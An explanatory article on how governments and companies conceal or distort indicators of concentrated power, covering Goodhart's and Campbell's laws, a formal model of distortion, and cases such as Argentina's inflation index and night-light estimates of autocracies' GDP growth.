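# How governments and companies conceal or distort the signs of concentrated power

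## What are indicators of concentrated power, and how can the people being watched distort them?

Concentrated power is control over decisions, force, money or technology by so few people that others can no longer check them. It cannot be measured directly, so people judge it from indicators, which are observable signs. These include statistics, institutions, election results, and disclosures such as published budgets and the reports companies file with regulators. The *watched actor* is the government, official or company whose power an indicator should reveal. A *watcher* is anyone who relies on the indicator, including legislators, regulators, courts, journalists, researchers, voters and other states. Much of the difficulty in relying on indicators is that watched actors often produce them or have some influence over the people who do.

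Some definitions are stricter. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) sets three conditions: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the arrangement then becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a world where a few people make all the important decisions. Both definitions describe an end state, but people watching for concentrated power want to detect it much sooner. The looser definition already covers a president who has captured the courts and police of one country.

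Concentrated power is an old subject, and AI has revived interest in it because people who control capable AI may need fewer soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate with them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and needed their cooperation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. Power centralization ranked among the five most severe. The experts who rated it gave, on average, an 18% chance of catastrophic harm from it by 2030, or 11% if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, and 23.5% of the whole panel put it among their top three concerns. These figures are expert opinion, and the category also included the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so part of the concern is about inequality. *PowerBench*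 (2026), a test of how far language models help users who want to shift power, cites a United Nations advisory body that lists power concentration among the risks of AI, and an Anthropic policy that forbids helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately.

80,000 Hours concedes that power may well stay spread out. AI may turn out less capable than expected, or ordinary regulation may cope, because voters, the press and most powerful people will resist newcomers "if they are able to tell what's going on".

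### Why power has to be inferred

A much-used definition comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He turned this into a number, M:

M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

Suppose the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 when the president appeals for a tax increase on television, and 0.1 when he does not. His power over the Senate on taxes through televised appeals is the difference, 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, he has no such power, no matter how often he appeals.

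Measuring a person's power requires estimating how likely an outcome is when that person does nothing, and records of such cases are rare. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators who had served continuously from 1946 to 1954 by how much the chance of a bill passing changed with each senator's position. Because nobody had recorded what the senators did before each vote, the researchers used the vote itself as the sign of what a senator had worked for. Dahl recognized that a "chameleon" who has no influence and simply guesses how the majority will vote would rank at the very top. The method also misses power used to keep a question off the agenda, because then there is no vote to count.

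The chameleon may not be trying to fool anybody, but a powerful senator who wanted to look weak could easily do so by siding with the losers on bills he cared nothing about. The *cost of manipulation* is what the watched actor must give up to shift an indicator without changing the reality behind it, and for this senator it is close to zero. An indicator loses value as evidence once people have a reason to change its reading, which is called the *Goodhart effect*.

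A ruler's power is harder to measure than a senator's because the real checks on it may be unofficial. Lee Kuan Yew stepped down as prime minister of Singapore in 1990, but first he created an advisory post for himself, and he had already warned a rally that he would rise from the grave if he felt something going wrong. *In the Shadows of Great Men* (Jiang, Xi and Xie, 2024) tries to measure how much such leaders limit their successors' power. Its index of a ruler's power compares how many publications name the ruler with how many name other prominent living politicians of the same country in the same year. The paper then examines how this score changed when a retired predecessor died. A living predecessor lowered an autocrat's score by about 17% of a standard deviation in the short run and 24% in the long run. The restraint seemed to work through who got and kept key posts, and little of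 it showed in elections, legislatures and parties, where an observer would normally look.

Visible signs of how power is distributed can suggest the opposite of what is happening. In *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, Kaire (2022) estimates how far elites in 204 autocracies could check their dictators. This can't be observed directly, so he uses yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the ruler habitually dissolved the legislature. He argues that elites need both a share of power and enough common interest to use it together. He cites the Mexican president Miguel de la Madrid, who recalled that his power kept growing once the regime let new political forces in, because the old guard had become dispensable. An observer who counted the groups in the regime would have concluded that power was spreading out.

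### What watchers look at

Most indicators belong to one of six types. Official statistics are the most familiar. 80,000 Hours supports its argument that power is still fairly dispersed by noting that no company earns as much as 1% of GDP, a comparison that depends on what national statistics offices report. A second type is elections and oversight bodies, such as a legislature that can reject the ruler's bills. Kaire distinguishes such bodies from those that only rubber-stamp. Budgets are a third type. A jump in funding for the president's own guard may be the first public sign that he no longer trusts the army.

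For companies, the indicators are instead their disclosures and the legal thresholds that require them. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Estimates like this rely on the sales figures companies publish. A law with a threshold might require a safety report only from developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation.

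When researchers have no direct count, they ask experts for ratings. *An index of personal power* combines ratings from two databases, V-Dem and Polity, on matters such as how far legislatures and courts constrain the executive. One V-Dem question asks how often officials "steal, embezzle, or misappropriate public funds". The answers are informed judgements, so they depend on what the experts could find out.

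The last type of indicator is a measure of public opinion, such as a poll on whether the president should have another term. These polls can be inaccurate even when nobody tampers with them, because frightened people give safe answers.

A watcher can sometimes counter all of these with an *independent proxy*, a measure of the same reality that the watched actor does not produce. Satellite images of night lights are the usual example for economic activity. The publication counts that Jiang and colleagues used are close to independent, although a state that censors its own publishers can affect some of the books counted.

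### Seven moves, and whom each one defeats

In a hypothetical country, the president has put the police under his own office and steers public contracts to companies his friends own. The indicator that bothers him most is the share of contract money that goes to firms with ties to senior officials, which the procurement office publishes in its annual report. This year the share is 40%.

He first falsifies the number, so the report gives 15%. Voters and most newspapers never look past that headline figure. An economist at the university knows it is false because she has added up every contract in the government's public register.

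The government then *stops publishing* the register and blames a new computer system. The economist now has a suspicion and can report that the register is gone, but she no longer has the data to measure anything.

A foreign institute uses its own sources to rate corruption in the country every year. The president can't write or withhold that rating, so he *puts pressure on the publisher*. A ministry hints that it may cancel a research contract with the institute, and two of the local experts who supply the scores lose their university posts. The next rating is milder. This time the distortion harms investors and other governments, who trusted the rating because the president had no part in producing it.

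*Staged oversight*, or Potemkin oversight, means elections, legislatures, watchdogs or boards that look like checks on power but cannot stop anything. For example, a president whose foreign lenders want an anti-corruption commission might create one with a building, a website and public hearings. But the commission cannot demand documents or halt contracts, and the president can dismiss its members at will. This deceives observers who make a short visit with a checklist and confirm that the commission exists without checking its powers.

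One of the few stubborn members left in the real legislature asks what the police have spent on a new surveillance system, and the government *classifies the activity*. Her committee receives a report after *redaction*, the removal of passages from a document before it is published or shared. Legislators and judges have a legal right to ask, which the economist lacked. Classification undermines that right because they either see too little to act on or see everything but may not repeat it.

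A court orders the police to list every surveillance system they buy. The order creates a *reporting scope*, the set of activities that a law or agreement requires an actor to disclose, and the government *moves the activity outside it*. The police stop buying these systems, and a state-owned company instead builds an AI model that matches faces to phone records, runs it in its own offices, and sends the police only names. This is *internal deployment*, the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, without release to outside users, and the order does not cover it. Nobody lies to the regulator who checks the police's list, and he correctly finds it complete.

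A president's staff can also *fabricate public support*. For example, if a polling firm finds that 60% of people oppose a third term for the president, his staff can fill the firm's online panel with *synthetic respondents*, AI systems that answer a survey while posing as people, so that the next poll shows a narrow majority in favour. This misleads first the pollster and the journalists who quote her, and then the citizens who would have objected if they had known how many others agreed with them. Kaire describes the same problem among a dictator's insiders, who hide their views because dissent is dangerous and so never learn that their colleagues also want him gone.

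Real governments do not work through the moves in order, and they often use several at once. But the sequence shows why one good indicator gives little protection. The economist relied on the register, the institute on its own experts and the legislator on her right to ask, and the government went after each of these. Fact-checkers can catch only the moves that involve a lie, such as a false number or a fake respondent. A government can close a register, classify a programme or shift it to a company outside the reporting scope without publishing anything false.

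### Distortion, error and lawful secrecy

Suppose an outsider learns only that the report gave 15% and that the true share was 40%. She does not yet know whether anyone cheated. The clerk who matched firms to officials may have missed firms that had changed their names, which would be *honest error*. The procurement office may have only four staff and no records from half the provinces, which would be *weak statistical capacity*. Or a statute may exempt defence contracts from the count, and the president's friends may do business in defence. That could be *lawful secrecy*, which means withholding information under a rule that the legislature passed openly, when a court or committee with access to the full record can review the decision. In *distortion*, the watched actor deliberately changes or prevents the reading so that watchers misjudge how much power he has.

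Intent separates distortion from the other three, but outsiders can't observe intent any more than they can observe power, so they have to judge by conduct. An office that has made an honest mistake will usually correct it when somebody points it out, and over the years its mistakes should fall in both directions. A weak office tends to do everything poorly, so its school and livestock figures will be about as bad as its figures on contracts. If the errors are concentrated in politically awkward figures and repeatedly make the president look good, innocent explanations become harder to believe. The categories can still overlap, because a government can understaff a statistics office on purpose and then blame the errors on weak capacity.

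Lawful secrecy is the hardest to tell apart from concealment, because both withhold the same information and the secrecy is often justified. 80,000 Hours expects little transparency about advanced AI, both because people seeking power will want to obscure what they are doing and because it may be technically difficult to share information about AI capabilities without leaking something sensitive. A company that withholds details of a model's hacking skills could be hiding a bid for power, protecting sensitive information, or both. The most useful question is whether anyone the watched actor cannot dismiss or punish has seen the full record. The surveillance programme in the imagined country fails that test, even if all its paperwork is legal.

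Sometimes an indicator is misleading because of how it was designed. Kaire criticises earlier measures of elite influence for assuming that an institution matters equally in every regime. Under that assumption, a single party gets the same weight whether or not the country also has a legislature or a dominant military. A country can therefore get a misleading score even if nobody in its government has tampered with the data.

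## Why are these indicators easier to distort than most?

The Goodhart effect can distort any measure, but indicators of concentrated power are especially vulnerable because the people with the most to hide are usually also the most able to hide it. A factory manager who fakes his output figures has to deceive a ministry that is more powerful than he is, while a president who controls the ministry, the courts and the newspapers faces far fewer people who could challenge his figures.

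### Two laws from the 1970s

Goodhart's law comes from a paper that Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, presented at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. The paper, republished as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), dealt with Britain's troubled experience of a new system of monetary control. Central banks were starting to use targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country chose the definition of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 might explain some of this, but, as Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that governments had picked as targets. In what he meant as a "humorous, throwaway line", he suggested that a statistical pattern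 "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known form in 1997, when she wrote that a measure which people turn into a target "ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody lies, but the American psychologist Donald Campbell was more worried about cheating. In a 1979 paper on evaluating social programmes (reprinted as Campbell, 2011), he proposed that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more the number corrupts the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was about political power. In Chicago, people trusted the census and were suspicious of the vote, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs and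 money, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

Campbell also described how some places judged their police by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many were confessing to crimes they had not committed. The pressure to improve the figure therefore distorted both the statistic and the justice system. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

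If he was right, the pressure on indicators of government conduct should have grown a good deal since then. Beaumont and Sending (2026), in *Governance by indicators and the re-politicisation of expertise*, report that the number of international indicators that rate countries' performance quadrupled in the 1990s and tripled over the next fifteen years. Policymakers use these ratings to decide which countries to shame and where to send money.

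### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people tend to lump together, only one of which requires an opponent.

*Regressional* failure happens with any inexact measure, because the reading is the truth plus random error. Suppose a foundation gives a prize to the ten countries whose courts get the highest ratings for independence. Some will have won because the raters erred by chance in their favour, so the winners' courts will on average be less independent than their ratings. If the truth and the errors both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a winner's true score is on average half as far above the mean as its rating.

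*Extremal* failure occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down in unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Election turnout could fail similarly. A rise from 55% to 75% may well mean more citizens think their vote matters, but a turnout of 99.8% suggests somebody is forcing people to vote or inventing the figures.

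In *causal* failure, the people monitoring an indicator make it uninformative by changing it themselves. For example, countries with anti-corruption commissions may have cleaner governments because honest politicians tend to set up such commissions. If a foreign donor then pays for a commission in every country, observers can no longer infer anything about the politicians from its existence.

*Adversarial* failure requires an opponent whose goal differs from the watcher's and who knows what she measures. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one form of it with Campbell's law and describe it with a simple model. The watcher's measurement is M = G + X, where G is what she cares about and X is everything else that affects the measurement. Her opponent sees which measure she has chosen, then selects for his own goal multiplied by X.

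For example, suppose an auditor clears the ministries with the highest transparency scores. G is how open they really are, and X is the credit they get for publishing huge documents that no outsider can use. An official who knows this will put his private deals in ministries that publish many of these documents. The auditor then clears those ministries, and the official's deals are safe. In the model, the opponent's selection rule can be uncorrelated with his goal across all cases and useful to him only among the cases the watcher selects. Somebody who tested the rule on every ministry might find nothing suspicious.

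Incentives can cause adversarial failure too. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India began breeding cobras because the British paid for dead ones.

An opponent can also make the other failures worse on purpose. For example, if a president's staff know where the random errors in a measure are, they can choose the ones that help him.

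### What distortion costs, and what the watcher loses

A simple model shows when distortion actually destroys information. Let x be the true concentration of power, and suppose the watched actor can lower his reading by m points. Each point is worth b to him, perhaps because foreign lenders become friendlier. Lowering the reading by m costs him (c/2)m², so his net gain is

bm − (c/2)m²

Because of the square, each extra point costs more than the last. If c is 1, the first point costs 0.5 and the fifth costs 4.5. He stops when a little more distortion would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when cm = b. So he chooses

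m = b/c

and the watcher sees x − b/c.

Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.5 for everyone. Then every reading is two points too low, and a watcher who knows this can correct for it by adding two points back. The actors all spend resources on a distortion that misleads nobody. Yet any actor that reported honestly would look worse than it is, because the watcher would still add two points to its reading.

But when c varies and the watcher can't see it, two governments with different true levels can look the same. Suppose both have a reading of 4. One faces a lively press and has c = 1, so it took off one point and its true level is 5. The other has c = 0.25 because its journalists are afraid, so it took off four points and its true level is 8.

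Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, analyse a general model of this problem, in which people differ both in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game the measure. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about what the observer wanted to know. Showing the data to more observers can also make it less informative for those who already had it. For example, an embassy's private rating of a government might be fairly accurate until a development bank starts using it to set interest rates.

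In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the same two economists work out how much a decision-maker should rely on a reading that people can game. β is how far her estimate moves when the reading moves by one point. In their numerical example, people's true levels and their ability to game the reading vary equally and independently. Their formulas then imply that the reading explains 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in the true levels. If she ignores the reading (β = 0), nobody games it and it is perfectly accurate, but she doesn't benefit from it. If she takes every reading at face value (β = 1), it explains only half the variation, and her estimates are no better than guessing the average for everyone.

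A decision-maker who keeps adjusting her rule to the data she sees will end up giving the data a weight (β) of about 0.68. Committing to 0.59 instead would lower her average squared error slightly, from about 0.32 to 0.29, because people make less effort to fake a good reading when they gain less from it. Keeping that commitment takes discipline, because once the data arrive she will be tempted to rely on them more.

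An indicator can stay informative despite manipulation if everyone is equally able to game it, or if those who deserve a good reading can produce one with the least effort, as strong pupils can with a high test score. For indicators of power, the second case would mean that governments under real checks find it easiest to improve their readings. It seems much more likely that governments without such checks find it easiest.

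### When power makes distortion cheaper

The numbers below are an illustration and do not describe any real country. Let x run from 0, where power is widely shared, to 10, where one person holds all of it. Set b = 1 and c = (10 − x)/10, so that distortion gets cheaper as power becomes more concentrated. This is plausible because a ruler who has already captured the statistics office and the courts has fewer people left who could refuse to help him or expose him. He lowers his reading by 10/(10 − x), and the watcher sees

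x − 10/(10 − x)

| True concentration (x) | Cost parameter (c) | Distortion (m) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 6.8 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 10.0 | −1.0 |

The reading rises with the true concentration of power, x, until x is about 6.8, and then it falls. Countries at 5 and 8 both get a reading of 3, so even a watcher who knows the exact formula can't tell which of the two that reading represents. A country at 9 looks like one where nobody has concentrated any power. If the index cannot go below zero, every country above about 8.9 gets the same perfect score as the countries below 1.1.

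A country's score would get worse for some years, then seem to start recovering just as the ruler was getting rid of the last people who could contradict him.

In this example, only countries above 9 can have a reading below −1, so among the countries that look best, a better reading means the true situation is worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives a general condition for this kind of reversal. If the gap between measure and truth follows a bell curve, choosing cases with high readings does limited damage. But if very large gaps are common enough relative to extreme true values, measure and truth are negatively correlated among the top readings. Deliberate distortion could easily produce such gaps, because a few actors can distort far more than everyone else.

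Frankel and Kartik find something similar when the worst actors are the best at gaming the data. They mention online sellers, since one who buys fake reviews probably also cuts corners on the product. For some parameter values in their model, the data become almost worthless to a decision-maker who keeps adjusting her rule in response to them.

### Changing the method of abuse

A government or company being monitored can also change its conduct so that an indicator no longer captures it, as the imagined government did with its surveillance system. The clearest evidence comes from research on political killings, which indicate how far a government can go without being stopped.

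Governments that join the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights promise to respect their people's liberty and security, and the United Nations monitors them. In *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the strategic shift* (2015), Caroline Payne and Rodwan Abouharb found that governments in the treaty were more likely than those outside it to switch from killing opponents to making them disappear. Abouharb explains in The Conversation's *Forced disappearances are on the rise* that a killing usually leaves a body and other evidence, but when somebody vanishes, the government can deny any involvement and boast that killings have fallen.

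If a security service kills 100 people one year, then kills 40 and makes another 60 disappear the next, an accurate count of killings will fall by 60%.

The study does not settle whether the treaty caused the switch. Governments choose whether to join, and those that care most about their reputation abroad may be more likely both to sign and to hide bodies. A change of method also doesn't show whether the total number of victims rose or fell. But Aguilar and Kovras (2018) similarly argue in *Explaining disappearances as a tool of political terror* that stronger norms of accountability and better reporting of abuses pushed certain regimes towards clandestine methods. The Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, notes that criminal groups also use disappearances to obscure evidence and keep homicide records low. Those groups have not signed any treaty, so the counting of bodies may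 be enough on its own to encourage disappearances.

Disappearances are harder to count than killings. Abouharb cites a database in which the number of countries with at least 50 cases rose from 12 in 2012 to 19 in 2015, though better reporting may explain some of the increase. Only 78 countries had ratified the separate convention on enforced disappearance as of 2026, according to JURIST's *A quiet twilight* (2026). Abouharb advises treating a fall in killings as a possible change of tactics until other evidence rules that out.

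### Why rulers might not lie too much

There is a good argument that this exaggerates the danger, because rulers need true information too. A president who falsifies harvest figures still has to know whether there will be enough bread. Producers can also meet his targets in ways that defeat their purpose. Campbell describes Soviet nail factories that made only the largest nails when planners judged them by weight, and only the smallest when planners judged them by number. A ruler who has seen this happen has some reason to protect honest statisticians.

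Anyone who distorts an indicator needs people to believe the result. Early in the Vietnam War, the American and South Vietnamese militaries published estimates of enemy casualties that were too large to be credible. The Americans then switched to counting only the bodies left on the battlefield, which gave a lower figure that others could check. Campbell thought that the US census and cost-of-living index were "relatively immune to distortion", even though the cost-of-living index already played a regular part in political decisions. Beaumont and Sending add that an index can lose its authority when the public learns that governments have gamed it, so a government that cheats too openly may make its own score worthless.

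Both points fit into the model. When watchers trust an indicator less, b falls, and when a ruler suffers from his own false figures, c rises. If b is 0.5 instead of 1 in the illustration, the reading keeps rising until x is about 7.8. If b stays at 1 but c never falls below about 0.32, the reading rises with x over the whole range up to 10, so the indicator reads too low but still ranks countries correctly. So the disagreement is largely about whether the cost of distortion has a floor and how high that floor is.

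A ruler's need for true information probably does not do much to keep published figures accurate, because he can keep the true figures for himself and publish different ones, although he then has to trust the clerks who have seen both. His need to be believed constrains him more, but only if somebody can check the figures and is free to say they are wrong. A ruler who is concentrating power will try to remove those people.

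Some people who monitor these indicators also prefer not to look closely. Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may tolerate manipulation. A lender that has praised a government's reforms for years has a similar reason to overlook it.

Judging people by a number can do damage even when the number is hard to fake. The American military began to judge units by body counts, and senior officers passed the pressure down to field commanders. Campbell partly blamed this for the massacre of civilians at My Lai.

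How much a ruler can distort an indicator also depends on how easily people can check it. Anyone who buys food can compare the official inflation rate with the prices they pay, but very few people can check how many prisoners the security service is holding. Economic growth is somewhere in between, and researchers have estimated how much autocracies overstate it.

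## How have governments falsified statistics, and how large is the distortion?

Measuring a falsification requires a second figure to compare with the published one. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, because falsification may have gone undetected where a government destroyed the true records or never collected any. Researchers found a second figure for the Soviet census of 1937, the Chinese harvest of 1958 and Argentina's inflation after 2007.

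### A census, a harvest and a price index

Soviet census takers counted 162 million people in 1937. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2019) reports that Stalin, who was claiming 168 million, had census officials arrested and then shot or sent to Siberia. The low count was dangerous because it partly reflected the famine of 1932–33, which the government denied. A new census in 1939 reported 171 million.

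The gap between 162 and 168 million is less than 4%, which is small compared with the other cases. But suppressing the first count also helped make the second look plausible. Together, the two counts implied population growth of 2.7% a year, fast enough to raise questions. Measured from Stalin's 168 million, the second count implied growth of 0.9% a year, which looked unremarkable. The 1937 results stayed secret until the last years of the Soviet Union, when historians gained access to the archives.

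During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials were afraid to tell Mao that his demands for more grain were impossible, so they invented large harvests, and the officials above them exaggerated further. The 1958 figure that reached the top was 50% higher than the real harvest. Each official's exaggeration could have been much smaller, because if four levels of government each raise the figure by just under 11%, the total comes out 50% too high.

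Mao's government sold millions of tons of rice abroad because it believed it had a surplus. Chan and colleagues blame these sales for the famine that followed, which killed around 30 million people. Demographers estimated that toll in the 1980s by comparing total deaths in population records with earlier trends. Unlike Stalin, who knew the true census figure and hid it, Mao's government didn't have a true figure because it had frightened its own informants so badly.

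A milder version of the problem persists in China. Li Keqiang, later the country's premier, allegedly admitted that its official GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces) was unreliable, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. County officials are more likely to inflate local GDP when they have a chance of promotion, and the central government adjusts for this when it calculates the national figure. Some evidence suggests that it has adjusted too little since 2008.

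Argentina's case differs because it happened in a democracy where anybody could check prices in shops. In early 2007 the government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and reported inflation stayed low for years. Chan and colleagues report that in 2011 the official rate was around 10%, while independent sources estimated inflation at 25% or more. Over four years, annual inflation of 10% raises prices by 46%, while a rate of 25% raises them by 144%.

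The economist Alberto Cavallo exposed Argentina's understatement of inflation with a program that recorded supermarkets' online prices every day. His 2013 paper, *Online and Official Price Indexes*, covers Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela from October 2007 to March 2011. In Argentina, his online index rose nearly three times as fast as the official one, while in the other four countries it came close to official inflation. Without that comparison, the Argentine government could have replied that online prices always rise faster than prices in shops. A new government dropped the discredited index after the late 2015 election.

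In 2022, the Turkish government reported inflation of 79%, while a group of researchers calculated 160%. *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (Briviba, Frey and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which seven out of ten Turks trusted the researchers' number more. An understated rate can still be useful to a government when hardly anyone believes it, because it lowers what the government owes on any pensions, wages or bonds that a law or contract ties to the official index.

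Governments can also distort statistics in less obvious ways than replacing a true number with a false one. Briviba and colleagues cite three from a classification by the political scientists Aragão and Linsi: guessing a figure that nobody knows, choosing the statistical method that gives the most convenient answer, and tampering with the sources before the statisticians start work. Manipulation through the choice of method is the hardest to prove, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a statistics office free of political pressure would have picked the same method. Critics accused Rwanda's government of underestimating poverty before a 2015 referendum that allowed the president to stay in office for up to two more decades. A World Bank adviser defended the estimates, arguing that there is no single best way to measure poverty.

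### Comparing reported growth with lights at night

Case studies cannot show how common falsification is or how large it is on average. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, estimated the average distortion in economic growth figures by comparing reported GDP with satellite images of lights at night. Places get brighter as their economies grow, and a government would find it very hard to fake the light.

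He combined three sources of data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. GDP figures came from the World Bank, which relies on what governments report. Brightness came from American military weather satellites, whose images are divided into cells of roughly one square kilometre, each scored from 0 to 63. Averaging the cells gives one number per country and year. He measured autocracy with the yearly *Freedom in the World* ratings from the American organisation Freedom House.

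Martinez then estimated an *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in reported GDP that goes with a 1% change in lights. Suppose true growth is always β times the growth in lights, and that governments of some type overstate their growth by a share s. Then

reported growth = β(1 + s) × growth in lights

The baseline is democracies, where s is assumed to be close to zero. If β is 0.3, a democracy whose lights grow by 10% will report growth of 3%. If autocracies with the same increase in lights report 4.05% on average, then 1 + s is 4.05/3, or 1.35, which means autocracies overstate growth by 35%.

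The numbers in that example are invented except for the last, which is Martinez's main estimate. By that estimate, an autocracy whose economy grows by 2% reports about 2.7%. The difference accumulates over time. An economy that really grew by 6% a year from 1992 to 2013 would have become 3.4 times as large, but a government that exaggerated annual growth by 35% would have reported that it became five times as large.

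The correction also changes the ranking of countries. In official figures, only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies of the period were democracies, compared with ten after the adjustment, according to Martinez (Harris School of Public Policy, 2022).

*Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth* (Magee and Doces, 2015), an earlier comparison with night lights, estimated that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. This is consistent with a 35% exaggeration if true growth is between about 1.4% and 4.3%, which is ordinary for most countries. The two results are not fully independent, because both rely on the same kind of satellite data.

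A higher elasticity in autocracies does not by itself prove that anyone lied, so Martinez checked whether the gap in elasticity between autocracies and democracies was larger when governments had more to gain from lying. An April 2018 draft of his paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?*, reports that it was larger in years of low growth, in the run-up to elections, and after a country became too rich for certain foreign aid. A poor government that wants cheap loans has a reason to look poor until it crosses the income limit for that aid.

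He also split GDP into its parts. Autocracies did not seem to inflate figures that outsiders can check, such as exports and imports, which trading partners also record. The excess was concentrated in public investment and government consumption, for which the government often has the only records. An honest autocracy might show some of this pattern if its growth came mostly from state spending, but then the other parts of GDP should grow more slowly, and total GDP should not grow faster than expected from the night-time lights.

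These corrections matter for research that uses official growth figures without adjusting them. *Revisiting the relationship between economic freedom and development* (Alvarez, Geloso and Scheck, 2024) argues that earlier studies understated how strongly economic freedom is associated with prosperity, because autocratic governments had exaggerated how well their economies were doing.

### Could honest governments produce the same gap?

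Economies that produce the same amount can emit different amounts of light. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) reports that the United States has been getting darker while its GDP grows, and that the elasticity between light and output is only about a tenth as large for agriculture as for urban activity. Satellites can detect the street lights of a new suburb, but not a farmer earning more and eating out more often.

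Martinez compares changes within each country, so differences between countries that stay constant over time do not affect his estimate. Differences in how their economies develop could still affect it. The gap remained after he accounted for economic structure, level of development and many other characteristics, but there may be others he could not measure.

It isn't clear which way such differences would push the result. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci, 2026) studied local economies in five countries from 2012 to 2019. Income or output density was almost proportional to light (an elasticity close to one) in Italy and the United States, and roughly so in Brazil. In Indonesia and Kenya the elasticity was well below one. If poorer countries generally have lower elasticities and autocracies are poorer on average, Martinez's method would understate how much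 autocracies exaggerate. But the paper compared places within a country, and relationships between places can differ greatly from relationships over time. Gibson and colleagues cite research on American and Chinese counties and states in which the elasticity between places was 10 to 28 times the elasticity over time.

Random error in the lights is a more serious threat. When a researcher uses a noisy measure to predict something else, the noise flattens the relationship she finds. In the simplest case that Fiaschi and colleagues consider, μ is the true elasticity, κ is the share of the variation in lights that comes from noise, and the estimated elasticity is

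μ(1 − κ)

Suppose every government is honest, but κ is 0.4 in democracies and 0.2 in autocracies, perhaps because many autocracies are growing quickly and their lights really do change a lot from year to year. The estimates will then be 0.6μ for democracies and 0.8μ for autocracies. The second is 33% higher, so a researcher could find almost exactly Martinez's result even though no government had falsified its statistics.

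Some evidence suggests that noise matters this much. *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, a World Bank working paper, allows the amount of error in the night-lights data to vary by country. It estimates an elasticity of 1.55 for emerging and developing economies, with only small differences between groups of countries. If the difference between democracies and autocracies were also small, much of Martinez's gap would disappear, though the paper's estimate does not compare them directly.

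Noise is a weaker explanation for his other findings. It would flatten the relationship by the same proportion for every part of GDP, so the figures for trade and public investment should appear equally reliable. Satellite errors also shouldn't change when a country stops qualifying for aid. These patterns are better evidence of deliberate exaggeration than the 35% estimate, which could be too high even if the exaggeration is real.

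Chan and colleagues also object that latitude, access to electricity and habits of using light affect how GDP and night-time lights move together, so they let the elasticity vary by country. This gives more cautious estimates of manipulation than those of Martinez or Magee and Doces. Chan and colleagues' study of 132 countries from 1992 to 2008 also found that when reported growth was one percentage point higher than the lights implied, the share of people intending to vote for the government later rose by about half a percentage point. This happened only in democracies. They interpret it as evidence that manipulation increases support for the government. Voters may instead have been rewarding real growth that satellites missed, such as better jobs in offices that close before dark.

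A statistical result can also depend on a few unusual cases. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) examined how many of Martinez's 3,895 observations, each covering one country in one year, would have to be removed to reverse his conclusion. Existing methods had found that removing a certain set of 110 (2.8%) would reverse it. The paper's own algorithm proved that removing 0.7% or less would not, whichever observations were chosen.

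Changing this result takes the removal of 110 observations, which makes it sturdier than some others tested the same way. In one comparison from a well-known study of cash payments to poor families, removing five of 4,543 observations was enough. A critic would also need a good reason to exclude exactly those 110. But five countries contribute 110 observations over the 22 years, so the average for all autocracies may depend heavily on a fairly small group.

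### What better satellite data might change

The satellites that Martinez relied on had known faults. Their brightness scale stopped at 63, so they could not register any further brightening in the centre of a large city that had already reached that level. Light also seemed to spill into neighbouring cells, an effect called blooming. The images came from six satellites whose sensors aged and gave inconsistent readings. Gibson and colleagues add that the satellites drifted in their orbits and that nobody recorded certain changes in the sensors' sensitivity.

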